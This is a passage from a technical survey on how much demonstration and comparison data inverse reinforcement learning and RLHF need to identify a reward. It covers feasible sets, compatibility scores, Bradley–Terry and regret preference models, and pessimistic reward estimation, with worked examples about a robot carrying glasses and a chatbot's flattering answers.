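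In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) ask how much data a learner needs to recover the feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the owner's behavior optimal. Their tasks last a fixed number of steps, H, and rewards are not discounted. The reward lies between −1 and 1 and may differ for each state, action and step. The learner estimates the transition dynamics by counting observed transitions, then computes the feasible set as though the estimate were exact.

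To measure the error, they use the Hausdorff distance between the true set 𝓡 and the estimated set 𝓡̂:

max{ sup over r in 𝓡 of inf over r̂ in 𝓡̂ of d(r, r̂), sup over r̂ in 𝓡̂ of inf over r in 𝓡 of d(r, r̂) }.

Here d(r, r̂) is the largest difference between r and r̂ at any state, action and step. The distance between the two sets is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other.

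For example, if an owner always takes care and the reward for success is 10, the feasible rewards for an accident are those up to −10. A learner that estimates the accident rate at 12% instead of the true 10% solves 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 y ≤ 8 and accepts any accident reward up to about −6.7. The estimated set contains every truly feasible reward, so the distance from the true set to the estimated set is zero. But the estimated set also includes −6.7, which is 3.3 away from the nearest feasible reward, so the Hausdorff distance is 3.3. Because of this error, the learner could accept a reward of −7 for accidents, and a robot trained with that reward in the real environment would rush.

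Metelli and colleagues prove that any algorithm with a Hausdorff error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ on every problem, must on some problem use an expected number of samples of at least

(1/1024) · (H³SA/ε²) · (½ log(1/δ) + S/5).

S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The theorem requires S ≥ 9, A ≥ 2, H ≥ 12 and δ ≤ 1/32, and the dynamics may change from step to step. If the dynamics stay the same, H² replaces H³ and the constant is 1/512. A sample is one query to a simulator in which the learner may try any action in any state at any step. This version of the theorem assumes the learner already knows the owner's policy, so the bound measures the number of samples needed to learn the environment.

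The factor HSA in the formula is the number of combinations of step, state and action to learn about. A small error in the dynamics can affect up to H later rewards, so each combination needs precision of about ε/H. That takes on the order of H²/ε² samples, so halving ε quadruples the bound. The log(1/δ) term comes from limiting the probability of failure to δ. In the proof, one hidden action reaches a good state slightly more often than the others, and the learner has to find it. The extra S appears because the learner must be right about all feasible rewards at once, which requires estimating the whole distribution over next states rather than a single average.

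Metelli and colleagues show that a simple algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It samples every combination equally often and stops when its confidence intervals are narrow enough. In the worst case, therefore, cleverer sampling cannot improve the rate by much. But with 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 7 million samples, while the algorithm's guarantee requires about 3 trillion. Such bounds are useful for predicting how the number of samples needed grows, but a designer can't use them to decide how much data to collect.

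A common way to shrink the feasible set is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. This helps identify the reward from unlimited data, but it can make the set unstable when data are limited. Metelli and colleagues show that, under this assumption, a tiny error in the dynamics can move the set by a large fixed amount. Suppose an owner prefers a path that leads to a terrace 51% of the time over one that leads there 50% of the time. If only the destination matters, she must like the terrace at least as much as the alternative. A learner that estimates 49% for her preferred path would infer that she likes the alternative at least as much as the terrace.

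The theorem guarantees that any reward in the estimated set is close to some feasible reward, but that feasible reward can be the zero reward, which is useless. Metelli and colleagues leave open how their guarantee relates to methods that select one reward from the set.

### Without a simulator

Outside a simulator, a robot can't jump to any state it chooses, and some states may be almost unreachable. Metelli and colleagues point out that no learner can then guarantee a small error at every state, so the guarantee has to weight the error at each state by how often some policy reaches it. By their account, the AceIRL algorithm of Lindner and colleagues (2022) needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples to learn by exploring. Its criterion is easier in one respect, because it compares the estimate with one reference reward instead of the worst case over the whole set, and so the bound lacks the extra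 factor of S.

Often the learner can't explore and has only a fixed dataset. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) considers a learner with recordings of an owner whose policy is deterministic, plus recordings of somebody else who may try other actions. If nobody in the data ever tries some action, more data of the same kind won't reveal what it does, so the feasible set can't be learned even in the limit. The paper therefore estimates an inner set, which lies within the feasible set, and an outer set, which contains it. The inner set consists of rewards that fit under every version of the dynamics consistent with the data, and the outer set consists of those that fit under at least one.

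Suppose nobody has ever rushed at the table, and let x be the expected reward of doing so. If rushing always ends the job, the owner's careful behaviour implies x ≤ 8. But the learner can't rule out that rushing leaves half the glasses on the table, after which a careful step earns another 0.8 × 10 = 8. In that case, the owner's behaviour implies x ≤ 0. With everything else fixed, the inner set is x ≤ 0 and the outer set is x ≤ 8.

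Their algorithm has separate requirements for the two datasets. It needs roughly log(1/δ)/ρ_E of the owner's trajectories, where ρ_E is the smallest positive probability with which she reaches any state and action at a given step. This number doesn't depend on ε because she always does the same thing in the same state, so one observation of each state she visits is enough. If the rarest one occurs on 1% of days, about 300 days give a 95% chance of seeing it.

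The other recordings have to reveal the dynamics. To control the largest error, the number needed is of order

H⁴ log(1/δ) / (ρ_b ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S_max),

plus a term that doesn't depend on ε. Here S_max is the largest number of states that the other policy can reach at any one step, and ρ_b is its own smallest positive visit probability, which serves as the coverage coefficient. If its rarest action becomes ten times rarer, the requirement grows tenfold. Actions with probability zero don't enter ρ_b at all; they widen the gap between the inner and outer sets instead.

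A second algorithm, PIRLO, also accounts for uncertainty in the estimated dynamics. With high probability, its inner set contains only feasible rewards and its outer set contains every feasible reward, but this guarantee requires more data. A reward that is guaranteed to be feasible can still be of little use. Lazzati and colleagues note that a reward of 0 for the owner's actions and −1 for all others always makes her behaviour optimal, and a robot that maximises it copies her.

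### Large state spaces and reward compatibility

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are useless when the state is a camera image or a helicopter's position. Ordinary reinforcement learning often handles such problems by assuming that the dynamics and the reward are linear in d known features. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that even under this assumption, the number of questions needed to learn the feasible set must grow in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if the learner may ask a deterministic owner what she does in any state.

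*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives a short proof using a one-step task with two actions, where the reward is θ for the first action and 0 for the second in every state. If the owner always picks the first action, any θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If she picks the second action in just one state, θ must be 0. The learner cannot rule out such an exception without checking every state. A learner that already knows the owner's policy doesn't need to do this, and the 2024 paper gives an algorithm for that case whose sample complexity depends on d and not on S.

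The difficulty arises because the feasible set rejects a reward for any deviation, however small. With a million equally likely starting states, one exception costs an owner with θ = 1 only a millionth of her expected return. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace membership in the set with a score, the return that the owner would be giving up if r were the true reward:

C(r) = max J_r(π) − J_r(π_E),

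where J_r is the expected return under r and the maximum runs over all policies. Lower scores mean greater compatibility, and the feasible set contains the rewards with a score of exactly 0. In their example, a person chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup is infeasible, but its score is only 0.01. If the muffin's reward is 0 instead, the score is 1.

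The CATY-IRL algorithm uses a threshold to decide whether a candidate reward is compatible enough. It first explores the environment so that it can estimate the best achievable return for any reward proposed later. To test a candidate, it estimates the owner's return by averaging the candidate reward over her recorded trajectories. It subtracts this estimate from the best achievable return to get the candidate's score, then compares the score with the threshold. If the estimated scores are accurate to within ε, the test can only misclassify rewards whose true score is within ε of the threshold.

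In linear environments, the exploration takes on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes, regardless of the number of states. In small environments without this structure, it takes on the order of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε², and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a better rate there. The number of demonstrations needn't grow with the number of states either. For a single candidate reward between −1 and 1, by Hoeffding's inequality, 2H² log(2/δ)/ε² trajectories are enough to estimate the owner's return to within ε. With 20 steps, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, that is about 3,000 trajectories. Scoring many rewards at once takes more trajectories.

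The score measures how well the owner's own choices do under a reward, not how well the owner would fare if a robot maximised it. In the muffin example, a robot that maximises the first reward brings cake. Lazzati and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 for soup, 0.99 for the muffin and 0 for cake has the same score of 0.01, but a robot maximising it brings soup. We can't tell from the owner's choice of a muffin whether cake or soup would be worse. A low score therefore doesn't bound regret, even when the estimate is perfect.

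### One reward from noisy choices

Kang's procedure computes a single reward function from an MCE owner's choice probabilities and one known reward per state. A learner with finite data can only estimate those probabilities, and the estimation errors carry over into the reward.

How large these errors become is easy to calculate in the two-state world, where the discount factor is 0.9 and the reward is 1 for each step that begins in B. Suppose the analyst knows the dynamics and correctly enters 0 for moving in A and 1 for staying in B. The value of B then satisfies V(B) = 1 + 0.9 V(B) − log P(stay | B), or

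V(B) = 10 · (1 − log P(stay | B)).

An error in the log-probability becomes ten times as large in the value, but part of it cancels when the procedure subtracts one value from another to obtain the reward. With 1,000 recorded choices in each state, the learned reward for moving in B has a standard error of about 0.09, compared with a true value of 1. This error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of choices in each state, so 4,000 choices reduce it to 0.045 and reaching 0.01 takes about 80,000.

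The error in predicted behaviour can appear to shrink faster when measured by KL divergence. The divergence between the owner's true choice probabilities and the estimated ones averages about 1/(2n) in each state, so doubling the data halves it. But this divergence is roughly the square of the error in the probabilities, so an error of order 1/√n gives a divergence of order 1/n. A 1/n bound on the fit to behaviour therefore does not mean that the reward converges at that rate. The same caution applies to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's faster bound, which also weights errors by their effect on the fit.

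Rare actions are the main practical obstacle. The error in the logarithm of a small probability depends on how often the action occurs in the record, not on the total number of choices. For the Boltzmann-rational owner of the glasses with β = 1, it takes about 50,000 choices at the table to estimate the gap of 1 between care and rushing with a standard error of 0.01. With β = 10 she makes far fewer mistakes, so the same accuracy takes about 2.2 million choices. A skilled demonstrator is better for feature matching but can reveal much less about how bad the alternatives are.

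If the learned reward is within ε of the true one for every state and action, any policy's returns under the two rewards differ by at most ε/(1−γ), so the policy that is optimal under the learned reward has a regret of at most 2ε/(1−γ). The same bound holds under new dynamics if the true reward depends only on the state and action and the entries for the known actions are correct. In the two-state world, a robot using a learned reward with errors of 0.09 would still go to B after the two controls swap effects, whereas the reward without correct anchors left it stuck in A.

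### What a user can do with each result

Feature matching is the natural choice when the robot will do the same job in the same place and the owner does it well. Its guarantee doesn't extend to a new environment. Suppose the owner who rushes one day in five moves to the house with the slippery floor, where one rush in five ends in an accident. If the robot tries to match her old feature expectations there, it rushes one day in ten, because that reproduces her old accident rate. Its return is 7.6, while always taking care would give 8.

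The feasible set and the compatibility score are better suited to checking a reward that has already been proposed. If an engineer proposes a reward of 10 for success and −5 for an accident, the score for an owner who always takes care is 8.5 − 8 = 0.5, a sign that the penalty is too small. A penalty of 100 passes, but so does a reward of zero everywhere, so the engineer still needs some other reason to choose among the rewards that pass.

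A single anchored reward is the only one of these results that a designer can use directly for planning in a new environment. It also relies on the most assumptions, since the model of the owner's mistakes and the anchors must both be right. Even then, it leaves S'-redistribution undetermined. If a non-slip mat cuts the accident rate in the glasses example to 1%, rushing becomes worth 9.7, but a robot using the learned average of 7 still takes care.

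## What can unlimited comparisons reveal about a reward?

Demonstrations show what rushing is worth on average, but not how much of that average comes from success and how much from broken glass. Comparisons can separate the two because the owner judges clips of particular outcomes. If the data are again unlimited and the learner has the right model of how she judges, what it can infer depends on which clips she sees and, less obviously, on whether she makes mistakes.

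### What each kind of comparison leaves open

Skalse and colleagues distinguish whole trajectories from fragments. A whole trajectory begins in a starting state and runs to the end. A fragment is a sequence of consecutive steps that may begin in any state and may contain no steps. A transition is possible if taking its action in its first state can lead to its next state, and reachable if it can also occur in a trajectory from a starting state. The table gives their theorems.

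| Data | What remains open | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with potential 0 at every starting state; unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of fragments | Impossible transitions | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; unreachable transitions | Yes |
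| Error-free ranking of fragments | Impossible transitions and the scale of the reward; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the step rewards and keeps zeros at zero | Not always |
| Error-free ranking of whole trajectories | At least the scale, potential shaping with equal starting potentials, and unreachable transitions; sometimes more | Not always |
| Error-free preferences between gambles over whole trajectories | The scale, potential shaping with equal starting potentials, and unreachable transitions | Yes |

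For fragments with Bradley–Terry mistakes, the proof needs only one comparison per transition. Set a single step against an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If the owner prefers the step with probability P, then

R(s, a, s') = (1/β) log( P / (1 − P) ).

With β = 1, the owner of the glasses would prefer an accident to nothing happening about once in 485 million comparisons, and from that frequency the learner would conclude that an accident is worth −20. It learns separately that success is worth 10. A robot with these two numbers can calculate the value of rushing for any accident rate. It correctly gets 4 for the slippery floor and 9.7 for the non-slip mat, whereas demonstrations could mislead it in either house.

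In the two-state world, however, every transition that occurs after the two actions swap effects was impossible before the swap. Comparisons collected before the swap therefore contain no information about any of these transitions.

Comparisons of whole trajectories cannot detect some potential shaping, because it shifts every trajectory's return by the same amount, which cancels in a comparison. This is harmless as long as the discount factor stays the same. Suppose the learner gives the halfway state a potential of 20 and the other states 0. The first careful step then earns 16 and the second −10, so the careful route is still worth 16 + 0.8 × (−10) = 8. If the robot later plans with a discount factor of 0.5, the careful route appears to be worth 11 and rushing 7. The robot therefore chooses the careful route, even though it is truly worth only 5. Fragment comparisons would have prevented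 this error, because they determine the reward of each step separately.

### What real data sets leave out

People are rarely asked whether a clip is better than nothing. Without that judgment, the scores have no fixed zero, and adding the same constant to all of them changes none of the comparisons. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives the usual condition for identifying the scores: a constraint must fix this constant, for instance by setting the average score to zero, and a chain of comparisons must connect all the items.

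Chatbot data usually don't link answers to different prompts, because people compare two answers to the same prompt. Adding any number b(x) to the scores of all answers to prompt x changes none of these comparisons. It doesn't change the trained chatbot either, since the factor exp(b(x)/λ) multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt equally. But if an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 5, we can't tell from the scores which is better. *ResponseRank* (2025) likewise concludes that RLHF scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons.

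The fragment theorem also assumes that β is known. Doubling the reward and halving β gives the same choice probabilities, so if β is unknown, comparisons can't determine the scale of the reward. The designer has to fix it by convention, as *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) does by making the reward weights sum to 1. Scale doesn't change which policy maximizes the reward alone, but it matters for a chatbot trained with a KL penalty, where doubling the reward has the same effect as halving λ.

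### Why a ranking is not enough

An owner who never makes a mistake reveals less than one who makes Bradley–Terry mistakes, because error-free comparisons show only the order of the outcomes. Suppose outcomes A, B and C are truly worth 0, 6 and 10, and the learner knows only that C beats B and B beats A. It may assign them 0, 3 and 10. Given a choice between B for certain and a 50/50 gamble between A and C, it takes the gamble, which it values at 5, over B, which it values at 3. The gamble is truly worth 5 but B is worth 6, so the learner loses 1 in expected true reward.

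The learner's error would have been detectable if the owner had made mistakes at the rates the Bradley–Terry model predicts. With β = 1, the owner would prefer C to B in 98.2% of comparisons. The log-odds of that rate, log(0.982/0.018), are 4, which is the true gap in reward between C and B. The learner's value of 3 for B implies a gap of 7 and a rate of 99.9%.

How much a ranking reveals about the reward depends on the environment. In the glasses example, any positive reward for success and any negative reward for an accident give the same ranking of fragments. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment where a tie reveals much more. It has a single state and two actions, one worth 1 and the other 1 + γ. The owner is indifferent between doing the better action once and doing the other twice in a row, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards and leaves only their scale unknown. For rankings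 of whole trajectories, Skalse and colleagues list changes to the reward that never affect the ranking, but they don't prove that the list is complete. It isn't complete for the glasses example, where changing the accident penalty from 20 to 5 leaves the ranking the same but is neither scaling nor potential shaping.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, find the same obstacle in chatbot training. A change to a chatbot may fix a factual error on one prompt but spoil the style on another. Binary choices show which answer is better on each prompt but not by how much, and Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can systematically find the model people would prefer overall. They also collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for better answers. Chatbots trained with these judgments did better on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard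 than chatbots trained on choices alone.

The learner can also measure gaps by asking about gambles. It offers the owner a choice between B and a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise, and varies p until she is indifferent. Here that happens at p = 0.6, so B lies six tenths of the way from A to C. This construction, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes that she ranks gambles by their expected return. It explains why only scale and harmless shaping remain undetermined in the last row of the table, even though the owner makes no mistakes.

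The Bradley–Terry method relies on a more fragile assumption, because it infers the sizes of the gaps entirely from the assumed form of the noise. Suppose the owner knows her ranking perfectly but presses the wrong button in 2% of comparisons, regardless of which clips she sees. If every pair occurs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts B exactly halfway between A and C. The learner will then prefer a 55% chance of C, which is really worth 5.5, to B, which is worth 6. More data would make it more confident in this mistake. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if a person's attention and default leanings may vary freely from pair to pair, any reward can explain any set of comparison probabilities.

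### Do people add up rewards?

So far the owner has judged a clip by the rewards in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people do this. They imagine two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall when the clip ends, just before the crash. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because only the scrape is penalized, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

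Their alternative is that people judge how far each decision falls short of the best one available. Without discounting, the regret of a clip is

regret = Σₜ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where V*(s) is the value of acting optimally from state s, and the log-odds of preferring one clip to another equal the difference in their regrets. With discounting, each term has a factor γᵗ. In the glasses example, careful work has zero regret and rushing has a regret of 1 whether or not anything breaks. An owner who judges this way prefers the careful clip to a lucky rush 73% of the time. An owner who adds up rewards prefers the lucky rush 88% of the time.

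The two models agree when both clips start in the same state, the environment is deterministic, and both clips run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions, so the choice between the models matters more for robots than for the standard chatbot set-up.

Knox and colleagues give three situations in which summed-reward comparisons fail to identify the optimal policies.

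- **Error-free answers.** Chance outcomes cause the trouble already seen with A, B and C, but it can also arise without chance if all clips have the same length. Suppose a robot can stop at once for a reward of −10 or take a two-step detour at −4 per step. The detour is better, at −8 in total. At −6 per step it would cost 12 and be worse. One-step clips give the same ranking in both cases.
- **Tasks that can end sooner or later.** If all clips have the same length and rewards are undiscounted, adding a constant to every step changes no comparison, even with Bradley–Terry mistakes. A reward of −1 per step makes a robot hurry to its goal, and +1 per step makes it avoid the goal forever. The fragment theorem in the table escapes this problem because it also uses clips of different lengths.
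- **One-step clips with an unknown discount factor.** Such clips can reveal that success is worth 10 and an accident −20, but not how patient the owner is. The careful route is worth 8 at a discount factor of 0.8 and 6 at 0.6, and rushing is worth 7 at either. Skalse and colleagues avoid the issue by treating the discount factor as known.

Under the regret model, unlimited comparisons identify the optimal policies in all three situations. A learner that fits the data perfectly must reproduce the owner's ranking of clips by regret. No clip can have a regret below zero, and a clip has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so the clips at the top of the ranking are exactly the optimal ones. Because the data include every possible clip of the given length, the top clips contain every optimal action in every state, which is enough to construct the optimal policies. The argument holds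 for any form of noise, provided the owner prefers the clip with lower regret more than half the time and chooses each equally often when the regrets are equal.

The guarantee may not hold when the environment changes. Regret depends on the reward only through the differences Q* − V*, and Skalse and colleagues prove that these determine the reward only up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution, the same ambiguity that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator leaves. An owner who judges decisions gives lucky and unlucky rushes the same score, so a robot that learns from her judgments can choose badly on the slippery floor, just as it can after watching her work.

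### What people did in the delivery task

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people online to test which model describes people better, and taught them to steer a delivery van around a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The participants then compared pairs of three-move clips. The researchers excluded 58 people who failed a comprehension test and 35 who at some point preferred hitting a sheep, leaving 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

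On answers held back from the fitting, the regret model had an average log loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin flip. These losses mean giving the recorded answer a probability of roughly 56%, 54% and 50%, so the regret model predicts better than summed reward, but neither predicts well. The grid is deterministic, so a clip's regret equals the value of its starting state, minus the rewards in the clip, minus the value of its final state. Fitting a separate weight for each of these three parts lowered the loss to 0.55. People gave the final state 94% as much weight as the rewards, but the starting state only 53%. They evidently cared about where a clip left the van, which summed reward ignores, but didn't fully correct for where it began.

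Both models produced near-optimal policies from about 180 preferences or more. With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often. But the summed-reward model reached near-optimal policies only after the researchers added pairs in which one clip ended earlier than the other. They added these pairs because the first round of data did not reveal the penalty for a move. With that first round alone, the summed-reward model always did worse than random driving, while the regret model was near-optimal. The constant that cancels in equal-length clips therefore causes problems in practice as well as in theory.

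This is decent evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip, but weaker evidence for regret in particular. The study excluded 65% of the participants, and because its task involved no chance, it can't show whether people still favor a good decision that turns out badly. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the interface.

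The regret model is also harder to use, because the learner has to estimate optimal values for every reward it considers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that contrastive preference learning avoids this by learning a policy directly from the comparisons, but that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler. A designer who assumes summed reward when people judge by regret will mistake Q* − V* for the reward, a confusion that *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines. In the glasses example, the learned reward would be −1 for rushing and 0 for taking care. This reward gives the right policy in the original house but the wrong one on the non-slip mat, where rushing is better.

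### Adding a second source of data

Adding a second kind of data can reduce the ambiguity that the first leaves in the reward. Skalse and colleagues call two sources incomparable when each rules out some change to the reward that the other leaves open. They prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either alone, since a rival reward must fit both.

For example, suppose an owner of the glasses always takes care and ranks fragments without error. Let x be the reward for success and y the reward for an accident. The ranking shows that x is positive and y is negative, which still allows 10 and −5, under which the robot would rush. The demonstrations rule this out, because care beats rushing only if 0.9x + 0.1y < 0.8x, or y < −x. The demonstrations alone would allow −5 for success and −25 for an accident, which the ranking excludes. Together, the two sources guarantee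 that the robot takes care in the original house and on the slippery floor. They don't determine what it should do on the mat, where rushing is better only if y > −19x.

Nobody can report exact Q-values, but in principle, combining them with exact returns of whole trajectories would determine the reward of every reachable transition. Exact Q-values rule out potential shaping but leave S'-redistribution open, and exact returns do the reverse. Any other reward that fits both must therefore differ from the true one by a shaping term that averages to zero for every action, so its potential satisfies Φ(s) = γ E[ Φ(S') ]. With γ below 1, the only solution is zero everywhere, because the largest absolute value of Φ could not exceed γ times itself.

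The sources that people can provide overlap much more. Boltzmann-rational demonstrations can't distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping, by S'-redistribution or on unreachable transitions. Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories can't distinguish rewards that differ by only some potential shaping or on the same unreachable transitions. Any reward that fits the comparisons therefore fits the demonstrations too, so a learner with unlimited comparisons gains nothing from demonstrations in the same environment, though one with limited data may still gain accuracy. Adding comparisons to demonstrations is more useful because it removes the ambiguity from S'-redistribution. This doesn't improve the robot's policy in the original environment, where the demonstrations already identify the optimal one, but it helps when accident rates change.

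## How many comparisons does a guarantee need?

A learner with unlimited comparisons knows exactly how often the owner prefers one option to another, but a finite dataset gives only a noisy estimate of each frequency, and many pairs may appear once or never. Suppose somebody has collected the dataset in advance and the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 is correct, so sampling error is the only problem.

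### Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the usual way of training a reward model. They assume that the reward of answer y to prompt x is a weighted sum of d known features,

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y),

where φ is the list of features and θ the unknown weights. The features have length at most L. The weights have length at most B and sum to zero. In a language model, φ is typically the network's internal representation just before its last layer. It has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3, according to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*.

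For the i-th comparison, let zᵢ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the other. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the allowed θ that minimises

−Σᵢ log σ(θ · zᵢ),

which is a logistic regression on feature differences. To measure the error of θ̂ against the true weights θ*, Zhu and colleagues use a norm that depends on the dataset:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_D = √( (1/n) Σᵢ ( (θ̂ − θ*) · zᵢ )² ).

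This is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gap, averaged over the n pairs that people compared. If the compared pairs determine all the weights that matter, then with probability at least 1 − δ

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_D ≤ (C/κ) · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ), with κ = 1 / (2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)),

where C is a constant that they do not compute.

The proof uses the slope and curvature of the loss to bound the distance between its minimum and θ*. Each comparison adds curvature p(1 − p) in the direction of its feature difference, where p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. Since no reward gap exceeds 2LB, p(1 − p) is never below κ, so the curvature raises the loss at least in proportion to κ times the squared norm of the weights' displacement from θ*. At θ*, the slope is an average of n independent errors with mean zero, so its size is of order √(d/n). The distance from θ*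 to the minimum is therefore at most roughly the slope divided by the curvature.

The factor 1/κ increases the required number of comparisons by a factor of 91 if reward gaps can be as large as 2, and by a factor of about 485 million if they can be as large as 10. The increase is so large because the bound allows for a dataset made up entirely of near-certain choices, which carry little information about the size of a gap. With C = 1, gaps of at most 2 and the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, an average error of 0.1 takes about 37 million comparisons. A direct calculation for pairs of nearly equal quality gives 1.6 million, which is still far more than most developers collect. However, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful prompts and answers usually lie close to a low-dimensional surface, so the number that vary independently may be much smaller than 4,096.

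The choice of norm matters more than the constants. If no two compared answers differ in some feature, an error in that feature's weight adds nothing to the norm, so the bound doesn't limit the error. If one pair in a million differs in it, the error enters the average only through that pair. The theorem therefore shows that the learned reward predicts the owner's choices well on pairs like those in the dataset, but a policy trained on the reward may choose answers very different from the ones compared there.

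### A lucky win that more data never correct

Zhu and colleagues show how badly this can go with a case of four actions, which we can read as four answers to one prompt. An answer either flatters the user or is plain, and either cites a source or doesn't. Flattery has a true weight of −1 and a source a weight of 0.1. (A third feature, zero for every answer, lets the weights sum to zero.)

| Answer | True reward | Learned reward after a lucky win |
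|---|---|---|
| Flattering, with a source | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| Flattering, no source | −1 | 1.4 |
| Plain, no source | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, with a source | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between the two flattering answers, which differ only in whether they have a source, so the learner estimates the weight on having a source accurately. The remaining comparison is between the flattering answer and the plain one, both without a source. The flattering answer is worse by 1, but it still wins with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. When it does, that win is the learner's only evidence about flattery. The likelihood then keeps rising as the weight on flattery grows, and the estimate stops at about 1.4 only because of the cap on the weights, which is 2 in this example.

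A greedy policy, which picks the answer with the highest learned reward, then gives the flattering answer with a source and has a regret of 1. Further comparisons of the two flattering answers improve the estimate for sources but do not change the estimate for flattery. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected regret stays above 0.1 however large n becomes (their proof covers n above 500), and by direct calculation its limit is about 0.27. The error in the norm, however, goes to zero. With 10,000 comparisons, an error of 2.4 in the estimate for flattery contributes only 0.024 to it. In their simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times at each size, the estimate converged in the norm, but the greedy policy did not become good.

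This example is extreme because the dataset contains only one comparison about flattery, however large it gets. Eleven would cut the chance of a misleading majority to 5%, and if even 1% of the comparisons were about flattery, the learned reward would eventually rank it correctly as the dataset grew. But a chatbot can give a vast number of answers, so there will always be some that people have compared once or never. Suppose ten answers have each been compared once with a good answer, and each is truly worse by 1. The chance that at least one of them won by luck is 96%, and if each has its own weight, the greedy policy then picks one that won.

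### Pessimism

The remedy is to score each policy by the lowest value that the data still allow. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic estimator works as follows:

1. Compute the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂.
2. Form a confidence set of all the allowed weights θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_D ≤ f, where f is the error bound above. The true weights lie in this set with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Choose a reference feature vector φ_ref, such as the features of a standard answer. For each policy π, compute the lowest value of θ · (φ_π − φ_ref) over the confidence set, where φ_π is the average of the features of the policy's answers.
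4. Return the policy whose lowest value is highest.

Leaving aside the cap on the weights, the third step has a simple solution. The lowest value is θ̂ · (φ_π − φ_ref) − f · cov(φ_π − φ_ref), where

cov(u) = the largest value of u · v over all v with ‖v‖_D ≤ 1.

This coverage coefficient is the largest possible error in direction u when the error has size 1 in the norm. It is large when coverage is poor.

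With 10,000 comparisons in the flattery example, almost every one concerns the source, so the source's coefficient is about 1. Only one concerns flattery, so flattery's coefficient is √10,000 = 100. With a radius f of 0.05 and the plain answer without a source as the reference, the plain answer with a source scores 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, while the flattering answer without one scores 1.4 − 5 = −3.6 despite its lucky win. The policy picks the plain answer with a source, which is optimal. This answer was never in a comparison, but the linear model lets the learner infer its advantage from the flattering pair.

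The guarantee follows in two steps. When the confidence set contains the true weights, no policy's score exceeds its true value relative to the reference. The chosen policy also scores at least as high as the optimal policy π*. Its regret is therefore at most the amount by which the score of π* understates its value:

regret ≤ 2 f · cov(φ_π* − φ_ref).

Since f is of order √(d/n), the regret is too, as long as the coefficient stays bounded. If only a fraction q of the comparisons involves the feature that makes the best answer better, the coefficient is about 1/√q. Reaching the same regret then takes about a hundred times as many comparisons when 1% of them involve that feature as when all of them do.

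The coefficient in the bound concerns only the optimal policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this single-policy coverage. A greedy learner needs the more demanding all-policy coverage, because an error about any available option may mislead it. A pessimistic learner lowers the scores of poorly covered options, so bad ones do no harm, but it also misses good ones. If the data barely cover the best answer, the theorem still guarantees that the learner will do nearly as well as any weaker policy that the data cover well.

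The reference is needed because a feature that all answers share cancels in every comparison, so its weight would otherwise appear completely uncertain and dominate the scores. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, but this would work badly in their own example. The most common answers there are the flattering ones, and if the flattering answer without a source is the reference, switching to a plain answer carries the penalty of 5 for relying on a single comparison. The policy then keeps the flattery and adds a source, for a regret of 1, regardless of that comparison's result. This is consistent with the theorem, because the coefficient is now 100 and the bound on regret is 10. Pessimism ensures, with probability 1 − δ, a policy at least as good as the reference answer, so a designer should choose a reference known to be acceptable.

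### Whether any method could do better

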